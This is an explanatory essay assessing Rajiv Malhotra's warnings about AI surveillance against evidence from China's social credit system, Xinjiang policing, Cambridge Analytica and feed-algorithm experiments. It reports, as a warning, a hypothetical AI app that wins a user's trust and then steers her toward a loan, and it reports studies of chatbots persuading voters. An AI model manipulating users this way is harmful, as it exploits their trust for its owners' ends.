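# Rajiv Malhotra on AI surveillance and China's social credit system

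## Who is Rajiv Malhotra, and what does he say about AI surveillance?

Rajiv Malhotra is an Indian-American author and the founder of the Infinity Foundation, a nonprofit in Princeton that funds research on Indian civilization. The Indian publisher Rupa published his book *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds* on December 25, 2020, according to *AI & The Future of Power* on his website, and most of its reviews date from 2021. In the book he argues that a government or company that gathers enough data about people, and owns the software that learns from it, can come to control them. China's social credit system is an obvious test of this warning. It is a collection of laws, databases, local pilot schemes and blacklists (official lists of people or firms that broke a given rule, with penalties attached) meant to make people, firms and officials keep rules and promises.

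Most of what is known about Rajiv Malhotra's career comes from sources connected to him. According to *Rajiv Malhotra: A Brief Biography*, on his website, he trained as a physicist and then as a computer scientist, specializing in AI in the 1970s. He worked in American business, ran information technology companies in 20 countries and gave up all commercial work in the early 1990s. In 1994 he set up the Infinity Foundation, which the biography says has made more than 400 grants.

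Before 2020, Indian readers knew Rajiv Malhotra as a critic of Western scholarship on India. He criticizes what he calls Western Universalism, which Ajit Balakrishnan, in *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, explains as the habit among Western intellectuals of treating their own history as the reference point for all humanity. In *The 5 Battlegrounds*, a set of excerpts on his website, Malhotra writes that British officials created Indology, the academic study of India, to build psychological models of Indians and govern them better. He calls this surveillance in today's jargon, and he sees digital platforms such as Google as its latest form. In a law-journal interview of April 2021, he said he had gone back to AI about five years earlier because he felt India was falling behind.

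### The five battlegrounds

Malhotra uses "AI" loosely, for a whole family of technologies that includes robotics, quantum computing and 5G. Two narrower terms do most of the work in his argument about surveillance. Machine learning means building software that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by hand. Big data means the very large collections of records about people and things that supply the examples. He divides the effects of AI into five "battlegrounds":

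1. Jobs and the economy: AI destroys work faster than societies can retrain the workers.
2. World power: the United States and China race for the lead in AI, and weaker countries fall into dependence on them.
3. Psychological control: people hand memory, judgment and choice over to machines.
4. The self: the success of AI spreads the belief that a human being is only a biological machine.
5. India: unemployment, poor schooling and imported technology expose the country to all of the other four.

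Malhotra discusses surveillance mainly under the third battleground, but it also figures in the others. In the first, surveillance is a business. Platforms, companies such as Google and Facebook that connect users, advertisers and sellers, record what these groups do and draw their wealth chiefly from those records. In the second, surveillance affects relations between countries. Malhotra's example is a deal in which Zimbabwe received surveillance technology from the Chinese company CloudWalk and gave it facial recognition data on Zimbabwean citizens. Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing an image of their face with stored images. He considers such deals a surrender of data sovereignty, a country's control over data about its own people and territory. He calls the resulting dependence on foreign owners of AI, data and platforms "digital colonization".

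The premise from the fourth battleground is that feelings and desires are processes that software can model. If so, a good enough record of a person can also be used to influence them. Malhotra, whose own philosophy starts from consciousness, rejects this picture of human beings as a final truth, but he thinks it works well enough in practice to be dangerous.

### From free services to control

Malhotra's argument starts from an exchange in which people get search, mail and social media without paying, and the companies get a record of what they do. He takes much of this from Shoshana Zuboff, the social psychologist who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In passages that readers have collected on Goodreads as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*, he calls free services a "hoax" and reports Zuboff's view that the transfer of data to the digital giants is theft.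 He is not quite consistent, since he also writes that most people give up their data happily and voluntarily, often without realizing it. The difference affects the remedy, because theft calls for a law, while people who give data away carelessly need a warning, which is mostly what Malhotra's book offers.

Software then turns the record into a model of the person. Malhotra describes a system that shows the user a pop-up, records whether it draws them away from what they were reading, and then tries another. After enough rounds, the system's owner has what he calls a map of the user's psychology, which shows how strongly they respond to flattery, alarming headlines or advertisements for something they searched for last week. He thinks this map may contain more than the user's spouse knows, because machines keep everything and detect reactions the user is unaware of.

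The owner uses the map to decide what each user sees next, and so to steer what they buy and, Malhotra adds, how they vote. He compares the dependence that follows to outsourcing, in which the supplier learns more and more about the client's affairs while the client forgets how to manage without the supplier. He calls the result "moronization", meaning that people lose memory, judgment and independence as they hand their choices to machines. Power over users' decisions eventually passes to whoever owns the model.

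The first two steps describe how online advertising works, and few people would dispute them. The argument depends mostly on the steering. A company can predict very well which headline a person will click and still have little influence over that person's vote or faith. Malhotra answers doubters by citing Cambridge Analytica, the British firm he links to the manipulation of the 2016 US presidential election. He also cites unnamed experts who claim that no part of human functioning will ultimately be beyond AI's reach, but that claim concerns what may become possible, not what present systems do. He says that people who hear they are surrendering control of their lives usually dismiss it as a conspiracy theory, which he takes as a sign of how little they understand. Treating disbelief this way makes his argument hard to refute without adding evidence for it.

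### Five stages of emotional engagement

Rajiv Malhotra makes the argument most precisely in an article for *Indian Defence Review*, dated June 29, 2021 in the *Reviews & Media Coverage* list on his website. He describes five stages in a machine's emotional engagement with a person. He gives no example, but a hypothetical one is a woman who sleeps badly and installs a free sleep app.

1. The machine learns about the user's emotions and builds a map of likely responses. The app records when she wakes and what she taps at three in the morning, and the data show that her worst nights come just before the rent is due.
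2. It establishes an emotional relationship that the user learns to trust. The app greets her by name each evening and asks how the meeting she was dreading went.
3. It offers personal advice, starting with gentle and harmless suggestions. She follows a tip to drink less coffee, and she does sleep better.
4. It substitutes a mechanized companionship that seems human. At night she now tells the app what she used to tell her sister.
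5. It influences the user to behave as the machine's developers have decided. The company signs a contract with a lender, and on a bad night before rent day the app recommends a loan.

The woman benefits through the third stage, and perhaps even at the fourth. The company can now use the same record that helped her sleep to tell when she is least likely to refuse. The same software can give good or bad advice, depending on its owner's instructions, so the sequence is not inevitable. A company with a different source of income, or a law against that kind of contract, could stop it at stage three. Malhotra presents the stages as the path the technology takes, and says less about what might block it.

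He published this more than a year before ChatGPT made it common to talk with software. The fourth stage was largely a forecast at the time, and it has proved more accurate than most.

### Two owners of the same power

Rajiv Malhotra uses the history of the East India Company to argue that if control belongs to the owner of an AI model, it matters less whether that owner is a ministry or a company. The East India Company began in 1600 as a modest private trading firm. Over some 250 years, it came to collect taxes, operate courts and run an army across many kingdoms within India, while remaining a private company. Malhotra sees today's digital giants as its return. His website quotes him as conceding that they have no flag or soldiers, but saying that they know more about people than governments do and can influence their choices. He sees states in the same role, describing Chinese firms that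 supply facial recognition to authoritarian governments as a new kind of colonizer, and China's government as better placed than others to collect data on its own population.

Malhotra's comparison with the East India Company captures how a commercial relationship can turn into rule while local leaders cooperate for private gain, which is what he accuses Indian elites of doing with their country's data. It is weaker as an illustration of psychological steering, because the Company could send troops to collect a tax, while a platform has no such means and depends on that steering for its hold on users.

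The two owners are not always separate. A forbes.com columnist's review, which Rajiv Malhotra's website reprints as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, quotes the book as saying that Google received more than 10,000 US government requests for private user information in one year and complied 93 times. The columnist concludes that a company that can ignore the US government can certainly ignore smaller countries. But that compliance rate is under one percent, which is strikingly low, and the 93 may well be a percentage missing its sign. If so, the figure supports nearly the opposite conclusion, that the state can usually get the data a company collects.

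Both kinds of owner need the public to accept data collection, and Malhotra's article lists the reasons they give. These include public safety, which is used to justify cameras, and convenience, which is used to justify cookies (small files that track a website's visitors) as a way to personalize the service. Malhotra calls these reasons pretexts. His evidence doesn't fully support that word, since a camera can both deter a thief and feed a database, and his own proposals for India include AI in law enforcement. His sounder point is that even when the stated reason for collecting data is true, it doesn't limit how the data is used later.

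### Talks and writings since the book

Many of Malhotra's talks repeat the book, but some extend it. In February 2021 he spoke with Vijay Raghavan, then chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. According to the Infinity Foundation's summary (2021), they discussed why privacy laws fall short when they rely on anonymity and server location, and how software can model specific communities. A company doesn't need anyone's name to predict how a district or a religious group will react to a message, so removing names protects individuals but not the group.

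In the law-journal interview of April 2021, Malhotra seemed to accept AI in farming, surgery and energy. He objected to surveillance of people because he thought it turned them into objects controlled by whoever runs the machine. In an article the same month, he welcomed new Indian rules that required social media companies to appoint local staff to hear complaints. But he thought the rules didn't address the real problem, which he saw as the power the companies get from their profiles of users.

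In one case, Malhotra blames an Indian government rather than a foreign company. In an interview with Madhu Kishwar, which Manushi published as *Crash of Civilization*, he discussed the data from the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. He told the law journal that Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, had let foreigners collect the data even after Malhotra had briefed him in person on the danger.

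On the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*, Malhotra returned to an older theme, Western universalism. He told the host, futurist Peter J. Scott, that algorithms carry it with them, according to the summary the Infinity Foundation (2022) circulated with the episode that March. On this view, a model of Indian users is dangerous partly because it is wrong about them, because its makers treat Western behavior as normal and correct everyone else toward it. This is in tension with the claim that the machine knows a person better than a spouse does, though a model could be accurate about clicks and still be wrong about what they mean.

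In a later Ranveer Show interview, which BeerBiceps published as *A Cyber World War Is Coming*, he added to his forecast that colonization through AI would start by 2030, with the United States and China in the race. This is one of his few claims that can be checked against a date, although he did not say what would count as the start.

*The Power of Future Machines*, a collection of essays published in 2023, applies the framework of the five battlegrounds to other fields. It opens with conversations with Malhotra and, according to the contents list posted on his website in 2024, includes chapters on national security and on bias in content moderation, the platforms' decisions about which posts to remove. According to Organiser's *Book review for ethical responsible AI* (2023), the contributors include people from the military, geopolitics and physics. Malhotra's own account has hardly changed.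 The biography, which lists his books up to 2024, describes the five stages in almost the same words as the 2021 article.

### How reviewers received the book

The Indian reviews selected for Malhotra's website were mostly warm. *Book review artificial intelligence and the future of power* praises his "supreme patriotism" and his scholarship, and approves of what the reviewer calls a devil's advocate approach. Rudra Dubey, who had interviewed Malhotra on friendly terms a few months earlier, also admired the book and singled out its account of emotional hijacking as one of the most intimidating parts. These reviews show that the warning found an audience, but they are little evidence that it is correct.

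Balakrishnan was cooler, though he thought Malhotra's background in computing made the book "worth a careful read". He pointed out that the notes, bibliography, glossary and index take up nearly a fourth of its 520 pages, and he mostly reported the argument without testing it. According to Manushi's *Has Artificial Intelligence endangered India*, Kishwar, though sympathetic, questioned Malhotra on his claim that the social sciences are obsolete.

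The forbes.com columnist was the most critical but still recommended the book. "A lot is fuzzy and his opinions," the columnist wrote, and corrected Malhotra on the technology: big data is simply a lot of data, not a foundation of AI, and developers train some focused systems on much less. This affects the surveillance argument too, because limiting data collection is less of a restraint on a firm that can build a useful model from fewer records. The columnist found the chapter on the self too metaphysical and the phrase "digital slavery" an exaggeration, but thought Malhotra had described well the risk of a few people manipulating the many. The book's hundred pages of references only partly answer the charge of opinion, since they can support what Malhotra says about the data companies hold, but not his forecast of what the owners will be able to do with it.

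## Does China's social credit system show what he warns of?

Rajiv Malhotra treats China as the country that has gone furthest in collecting data about its own people. In his *Indian Defence Review* article, he attributes this to its form of government, and writes that its citizens are used to losing their privacy and believe everyone benefits. "There is no serious resistance to surveillance in China," he concludes. In the book excerpts on his website, he adds that China has put more data into its AI systems than any other country. He does not name the social credit system in any of the published excerpts.

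Malhotra also admires China for keeping foreign platforms out from the start and building its own, which he wishes India had done. According to a reviewer for Manushi, he wonders whether India could borrow the "gamification of society" he sees in China and the United States, and use it to "install Vedic principles". Gamification means rewarding behavior with points and prizes, as some Chinese cities have done. The reviewer objected that this would require someone to write and enforce a dogma, while dharma rests on the freedom to reason. If the review reports him correctly, Malhotra objects less to the method than to the people who use it.

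### The 2014 plan and the court blacklist

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its plan for a social credit system in June 2014, with 2020 as the target date. Officials were worried about unpaid debts, unsafe food, fake goods and local governments that broke promises. The plan covered four areas: government, business, society and the courts. It didn't call for a score for every citizen. Analysts at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, write that the system is about much more than surveillance and loyalty, though they count social control among its aims. Most of the records concern companies, such as a factory's pollution fines or a restaurant's failed inspections.

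The part that affects individuals most is the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people who ignore court judgments, which dates from 2013. If a restaurant owner loses a lawsuit over 300,000 yuan he owes a supplier, for example, and doesn't pay, the supplier can ask the court to enforce the judgment. The court then orders him to declare his property and searches for bank accounts in his name. Once the payment deadline passes, it can also bar him from luxury spending, which includes flights, high-speed trains, expensive hotels and high-fee private schools for his children. He may face these limits even if he doesn't have the money to pay.

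The blacklist is for debtors who behave dishonestly. Suppose the restaurant owner moves his savings into his brother's account. The court can then put him on the list, sometimes after a grace period of one to three months, and publish his name. Other agencies may turn him down for subsidies or senior posts, because 44 government bodies agreed in 2016 to penalize people on the court's list. If he thinks the listing is a mistake, he can ask for a correction, and the court has 15 days to review his request. If he pays, the court must remove him within three working days. Otherwise, a listing for hiding assets normally lasts two years, and he still owes the money afterward.

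This procedure needs almost no AI. A judge decides who goes on the list, and the ticket seller's computer checks a passenger's identity number against it. Nobody has to model the restaurant owner's feelings or predict what he will do next. The penalties work because he knows about them, whereas Malhotra mainly fears influence that people don't notice.

The list is still a powerful tool, and officials can abuse it. The journalist Liu Hu, who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case and later found that he couldn't buy a plane ticket because the court had listed him. Chinese authorities reported that they blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets in 2018, which may include repeated attempts by the same person. More recently, the courts have become more lenient. The Supreme People's Court reported about 2.46 million new listings and about 2.82 million removals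 in 2024. New listings fell 23 percent from the year before, the first fall in a decade.

### Rongcheng's points and Sesame Credit

Some local governments did try behavioral scoring, turning records of what a person does into a rating that affects how others treat them. The best-known scheme was in Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province. Residents started with 1,000 points. They lost five for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award for something like a heroic act. People with the highest grades got discounts on winter heating and better terms on bank loans. Much of the scoring depended on clerks and neighborhood officials who wrote down what people had done. The city made participation voluntary in 2021, after the central government told local authorities to stop inventing penalties with no basis in law.

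Ant Financial, a private company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015. It gave users who signed up a score between 350 and 950, based partly on their purchases and payments. According to Asia Society's *Social Credit Scores in a Low-Trust Society*, the benefits of a high score on such apps ranged from renting a bicycle without a deposit to skipping lines at hospitals. Sesame Credit was closer to what Malhotra describes than anything the courts did, because a company used software to judge people by their activity on its platform. But it worked mainly as a loyalty program. The central bank refused to license it as a provider of personal credit reports, partly because a company that sells goods and loans has an interest in the scores it gives.

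The Supreme People's Court did share its blacklist with Sesame Credit, so a debtor who ignored a judgment could lose points and find it harder to shop on Alibaba's sites. Malhotra is right that a state and a company can combine their power over the same person. In this case, though, the state had more power than the company, since it supplied the list and decided whether the company got a license.

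### Why so many people believed in a single score

China has never had a single national score for each citizen, though many foreign accounts said it did or soon would. Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage* (2018) reported that the government was monitoring citizens and assigning them a "score" for their behavior. In a speech the same month, US Vice President Mike Pence warned of an "Orwellian" social credit score by 2020. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) described a system of political control that included scores for individuals, drawn from public records and private platforms.

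These accounts combined real things. Sesame Credit gave people a score, Rongcheng gave them points, and the courts stopped debtors from flying. A reader who heard about all three could easily imagine a single system behind them. The 2014 plan ended in 2020, which made that year look like a launch date, and The China Story's *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares* forecast a national rollout then. The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, also means trustworthiness, which added to the confusion. Many viewers had also seen a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which strangers rate each other out of five.

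Speakers at the Asia Society's event, including Rogier Creemers, a scholar who helped bring the plan to foreign attention in 2015, complained that Western reporters kept confusing government schemes with commercial ones. The China watcher Manya Koetse called it "just lazy journalism". Creemers was more forgiving and pointed out that he had needed two and a half years to check the facts for his own paper.

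### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In recent years the central government has been making the system more uniform and narrower. In March 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 guidelines for it. Under these, agencies should share records across the country, base penalties on law or national policy, and keep each penalty in proportion to the offense. The guidelines are also meant to make it easier for a person or firm that has corrected a violation to get the record taken down, a process called "credit repair."

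New national rules on credit repair, which took effect in April 2026, sort violations into minor, ordinary and serious ones. Agencies generally don't publish minor violations, but they publish ordinary ones for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. Separately, the central bank made a one-time offer to remove overdue loans of up to 10,000 yuan each from people's credit reports if they repaid them by the end of March 2026. The government's more immediate problem was a weak economy, with millions of people shut out of borrowing and business. It would have had little reason to limit or clear these records if its main aim were to keep a permanent record to use against each citizen.

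The system still has no general law. The government published a draft in November 2022, but the legislature had not passed it by the end of 2025. For now, the rules come from party documents, national lists of permitted penalties, court rules and local regulations. Officials can therefore change them fairly easily, and could end the current leniency by doing so.

### Cameras, city brains and Xinjiang

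China's AI policing fits Malhotra's warning much better than social credit does. By 2017, its Skynet program had 20 million cameras that could detect vehicles and pedestrians, according to *Tyranny of City Brain*. A second program, Sharp Eyes, set out to cover all key public places. Its name comes from a Cultural Revolution saying that encouraged people to inform on each other. Cameras alone produce more footage than police can watch, but *Tyranny of City Brain* argues that AI solves this problem because software can search the footage as it comes in and pick out a face or a car. The National Endowment for Democracy's *China Emerging Technologies Report* (2025) describes the next step, "city brains", which combine data from many sources across a city.

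Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, is the extreme case. The Carnegie Endowment lists DNA samples, chat histories, medical records and bank details among the data authorities combine there and in Tibet. Police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that connects officers to it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), and found that the platform flagged people for using unusual amounts of electricity, avoiding their neighbors or having WhatsApp on their phones. It then assigned an officer to investigate.

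The authorities could detain people whom the platform flagged. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps.

Here a state did use mass data to control people, but not through the steps Malhotra describes, in which a machine wins a person's trust and then steers their choices. Many of the rules in the app were simple conditions, such as checking whether a car's driver was its registered owner. The platform was dangerous because the police could lock people up without a trial, and they could do so even with a crude rule that wrongly flagged thousands of people.

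Newer software may be less crude. According to an interview in Global Issues, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), state-funded institutions are building language models, the technology behind chatbots, in Tibetan and Uyghur. The models scan text, audio and video for dissent, religious activity or support for minority culture. Minority languages used to give their speakers some protection because the police had too few people who understood them.

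### Does facial recognition prevent protests?

The best evidence on whether AI policing works comes from the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. Yang and Yuchtman discussed AI and surveillance in 2022 at CSIS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript that year as *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*. For their main study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), the four economists searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial recognition, and compared these with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest from a database of news reports. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition for their police in the three months after unrest in their area.

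It is harder to find out whether the purchases prevented later protests, because a government that expects trouble may buy more cameras. To get around this, the economists used the weather, which the police can't control and which makes people more likely to protest when it is good. When the weather favored protest, places that had already bought more facial recognition had less unrest than places that had bought less. The companies also benefited, producing about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before, including products for ordinary customers.

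This supports two of Malhotra's claims, that surveillance helps a government keep control and that states and companies strengthen each other. An important weakness is that the economists could count only the protests that reached the news, and a city that buys more cameras may also get better at suppressing coverage. The study also doesn't show whether the cameras helped the police arrest organizers or only frightened people into staying home.

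### Is there really no serious resistance?

Surveys support Malhotra less than they first seem to. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users about government and commercial social credit systems. Eighty percent approved of them and only 1 percent disapproved. Many saw the systems as a way to punish cheats and fill gaps in the law. However, only 7 percent knew that they were part of a government system, so most of the approval came from people who had no experience of one or didn't know that they had.

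In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested how much this support depends on what people have heard, using an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Students who read that the government could use the system for repression supported it significantly less. Reading that it kept order made no difference, presumably because state media had already told them so. In a separate national survey, people who had learned about social credit from state media were more supportive than others. Malhotra writes that China's population is "sold on" surveillance, and the phrase is apt because the government that promotes surveillance also controls what people can read about it. The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, an interview with the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin, also discusses how little the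 Chinese public knows about privacy.

People do object when they can see how surveillance affects them. In 2019 the law professor Guo Bing sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had begun requiring face scans from season-ticket holders. The courts ordered the park to delete his data and pay him about 1,000 yuan. In a survey by a Chinese newspaper's research center that year, 74 percent of respondents wanted an alternative to face scans. Since June 2025, national rules have required businesses to offer one in most cases, though the rules place few limits on police cameras.

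Citizens have also pushed back against local officials. In 2020 the city of Suzhou introduced a "civility code" that would have scored residents on their behavior. After an outcry online, the city said within days that it was only a voluntary trial. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou used a public health app to commit the kind of abuse that people fear from social credit. They changed the Covid health codes of 1,317 people to red, which kept them from traveling. Many were bank customers who wanted to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. The case caused anger across the country, and the authorities punished five officials.

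Open opposition to police surveillance is much rarer and far more dangerous. During the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, some people covered their faces and switched phones, but the police still traced many of them, partly through phone location data. Malhotra's sentence is roughly right about organized resistance to the security services but wrong about lawsuits and public anger, which have forced companies and local governments to back down. The lack of protest is also poor evidence that people have accepted surveillance when the police can jail them for protesting.

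### What happened in Zimbabwe?

Malhotra's main example of exported surveillance is CloudWalk's deal with Zimbabwe. *Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) describes the deal more cautiously than he does. CloudWalk "reportedly signed a deal" in April 2018 to supply Zimbabwe's security services and build a national image database. CloudWalk was also supplying police in Xinjiang, so the US government restricted American exports to it in 2020. The Zimbabwean images would have been valuable to CloudWalk because software trained mostly on Chinese faces makes more mistakes with African faces.

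Malhotra writes as if the exchange were already taking place, and adds that the Chinese "will effectively own and control" the data. Reports that the two sides signed an agreement are easy to find, but evidence that Zimbabwe built the database or sent its citizens' facial data to China is hard to find. The deal shows what a Chinese company wanted and what an African government was willing to discuss, which is troubling but doesn't prove digital colonization.

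China does export surveillance technology widely. According to China Leadership Monitor, Chinese manufacturers have made camera networks with facial recognition cheap enough for almost any government, often with loans from Chinese banks. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. That timing suggests that the buyers mainly want power over their own citizens. Malhotra sees these governments as China's new colonies, but many of them seem to be willing customers, and the people under surveillance lose the most.

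## Can Western platforms control what their users think and how they vote?

Rajiv Malhotra's case against Facebook and Google depends on whether they can change minds. His article *AI & Its Social Impact* lists what he thinks they record about each user: finances, relationships, beliefs, emotional states, vulnerabilities and "triggers". The companies also decide whom to ban, whose posts to amplify and whom to "shadow ban", which means hiding someone's posts from others without saying so. He writes that algorithms that do this can win votes for a candidate or converts for a religion, and that people have already used them to start riots in India, Hong Kong and the Middle East.

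Malhotra thinks Indian democracy is especially exposed because the platforms' owners are foreign. In the excerpts on his website, he writes that they have "no legal accountability in India" and that their algorithms carry the social and political premises of an American elite. He compares their taking sides in Indian controversies to British divide-and-rule. At a panel on the book, which Banerjea summarized in *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra's AI Book*, he said the companies escalate any Indian complaint until it reaches a US court, where they blame the algorithm.

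Malhotra exaggerates his point about the courts. India's competition regulator fined Google about 13.4 billion rupees in 2022 over its Android phone software, a tribunal upheld the fine, and Google paid. In 2021 India's Supreme Court ruled that a committee of the Delhi legislature could summon Facebook's India chief to answer questions about riots in the city. Malhotra's point holds better for ordinary users, who rarely learn why their posts have vanished and can seldom afford to sue.

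He also treats three claims as one: that platforms can predict what people are like, that they choose what people see, and that they can change what people believe and do. The evidence for the first two is strong. The evidence that platforms can change beliefs and behavior is mixed, though it is better now than when he wrote the book.

### What can a platform learn from Facebook likes?

In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues tried to predict the traits of 58,000 volunteers from the pages they had liked on Facebook. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which about 85 percent of the time. Two years later Kosinski and others tested something close to Malhotra's claim that machines know people better than their spouses do. More than 86,000 volunteers filled in a personality questionnaire, and some had a friend, relative or spouse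 fill one in about them. Software using 10 of a volunteer's likes matched the volunteer's own answers better than a colleague did, and with 300 likes it did slightly better than a spouse.

Malhotra's claim has support, but only for a few broad traits, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is. Even for these traits, the average correlation between the software's ratings and people's own answers was about 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. Software this accurate can sort millions of people into useful groups, but it will still be wrong about many of them.

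### Did the Russians use Cambridge Analytica?

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, promised to turn this kind of prediction into votes. It obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher whose quiz app collected data on the roughly 300,000 people who installed it and on their friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, including about 560,000 in India. An essay in Open, *Mind control by machines is a serious threat to democracy*, complained that India had so far sent the firm only six questions. Indian federal investigators opened a case in 2021.

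In his *Indian Defence Review* article, Malhotra tells doubters that "the Russians hacked the 2016 US presidential election" using Facebook and Cambridge Analytica. This combines two separate episodes. Cambridge Analytica worked for the campaigns of Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump. Russian government hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, while a company in St. Petersburg, the Internet Research Agency, ran fake American accounts on social media. The US special counsel charged people from both Russian operations in 2018, and neither indictment accused Cambridge Analytica of anything.

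The UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized Cambridge Analytica's servers and investigated for more than two years. It fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018 for failing to protect users' data. In its final letter to Parliament in October 2020, it reported that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some of the firm's own staff doubted how reliable the predictions were. The regulator found no further evidence of Russian involvement on the servers. The firm's chief executive had offered to help WikiLeaks with Clinton's emails, but WikiLeaks said it refused. Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica and the Russians worked together.

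The inquiry concerned data protection, so it didn't measure whether the firm's advertisements changed any votes. The evidence about the Russian accounts is better. Swaminomics' *Russian 'help' to Trump holds important poll lessons for India* reports Facebook's estimate that 126 million people were exposed to their content, and adds that many analysts thought this trivial beside the 33 trillion posts Americans saw between 2015 and 2017. In a 2023 study of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users, the political scientist Gregory Eady and colleagues compared survey answers from before and after the election with the posts each person could have seen. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of those exposed were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

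Their study covered only one platform and was not an experiment. It also leaves out the stolen emails, which newspapers and television covered for weeks and which may have mattered more. Any effect the emails had came through ordinary news coverage, which doesn't depend on a psychological map of the voter. The phrase "hacked the election" is also misleading, since Russian hackers broke into the voter database in Illinois, but US investigators found no evidence that they changed any votes.

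### What happens when researchers change the feed?

Feed algorithms choose what people see, but how much that choice matters is an open question. During the 2020 US election, Facebook's parent company let academics change the feeds of consenting users. In one experiment, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, some users saw the newest posts first for three months instead of the algorithm's selection. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Of two further experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, one cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and the other removed reshared posts. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that neither change made people's opinions less polarized.

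These results count against the idea that the feed maintains voters' opinions from day to day. They are weaker evidence about a feed's long-term effects, because participants had already used the algorithm for years. Facebook had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the normal feed in the comparison probably contained less misinformation than usual.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when people start using an algorithm as well as when they stop. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy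 priorities. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which helps explain the results from 2020. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organizations. New users of the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a switch to a chronological feed. The groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, because people had originally chosen their own settings. The results come from one platform in one summer, but they are the best support so far for Malhotra's view that whoever owns the algorithm can shift opinion.

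These findings fit less well with Malhotra's description of built-in American values as a single package. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans, while he and many of his readers complain mostly of liberal bias. The term "American values" covers both kinds of bias, and a platform's politics can change with its owner.

Other researchers have reordered feeds without the companies' help. In a 2025 experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a slower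 effect, in which rankings that reward engagement polarize an audience over time, and reports a controlled experiment that supports it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative algorithms in a large field experiment. The algorithms reduced polarization, though only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. The effect of a feed on any one person is usually small.

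Small effects can matter in a close election. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. The political scientist Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder brought out 340,000 extra voters, most of them friends of the people who saw it. A company that showed such a reminder only to one party's supporters could decide a close race without changing anyone's opinion, and outsiders might never notice.

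Search engines may have more influence over undecided voters. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments with a mock search engine, including one with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. They concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more. However, they asked people soon after a single search how they would vote, and had no evidence that Google had ever biased its results this way.

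### How persuasive are AI chatbots?

Research on chatbots is now better evidence for Malhotra's warning than Cambridge Analytica. In a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in late 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved support by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and a trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced shifts of more than ten points.

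People can move a few points on such a scale without changing their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 in their support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. The participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the trials are a weak test of hidden influence.

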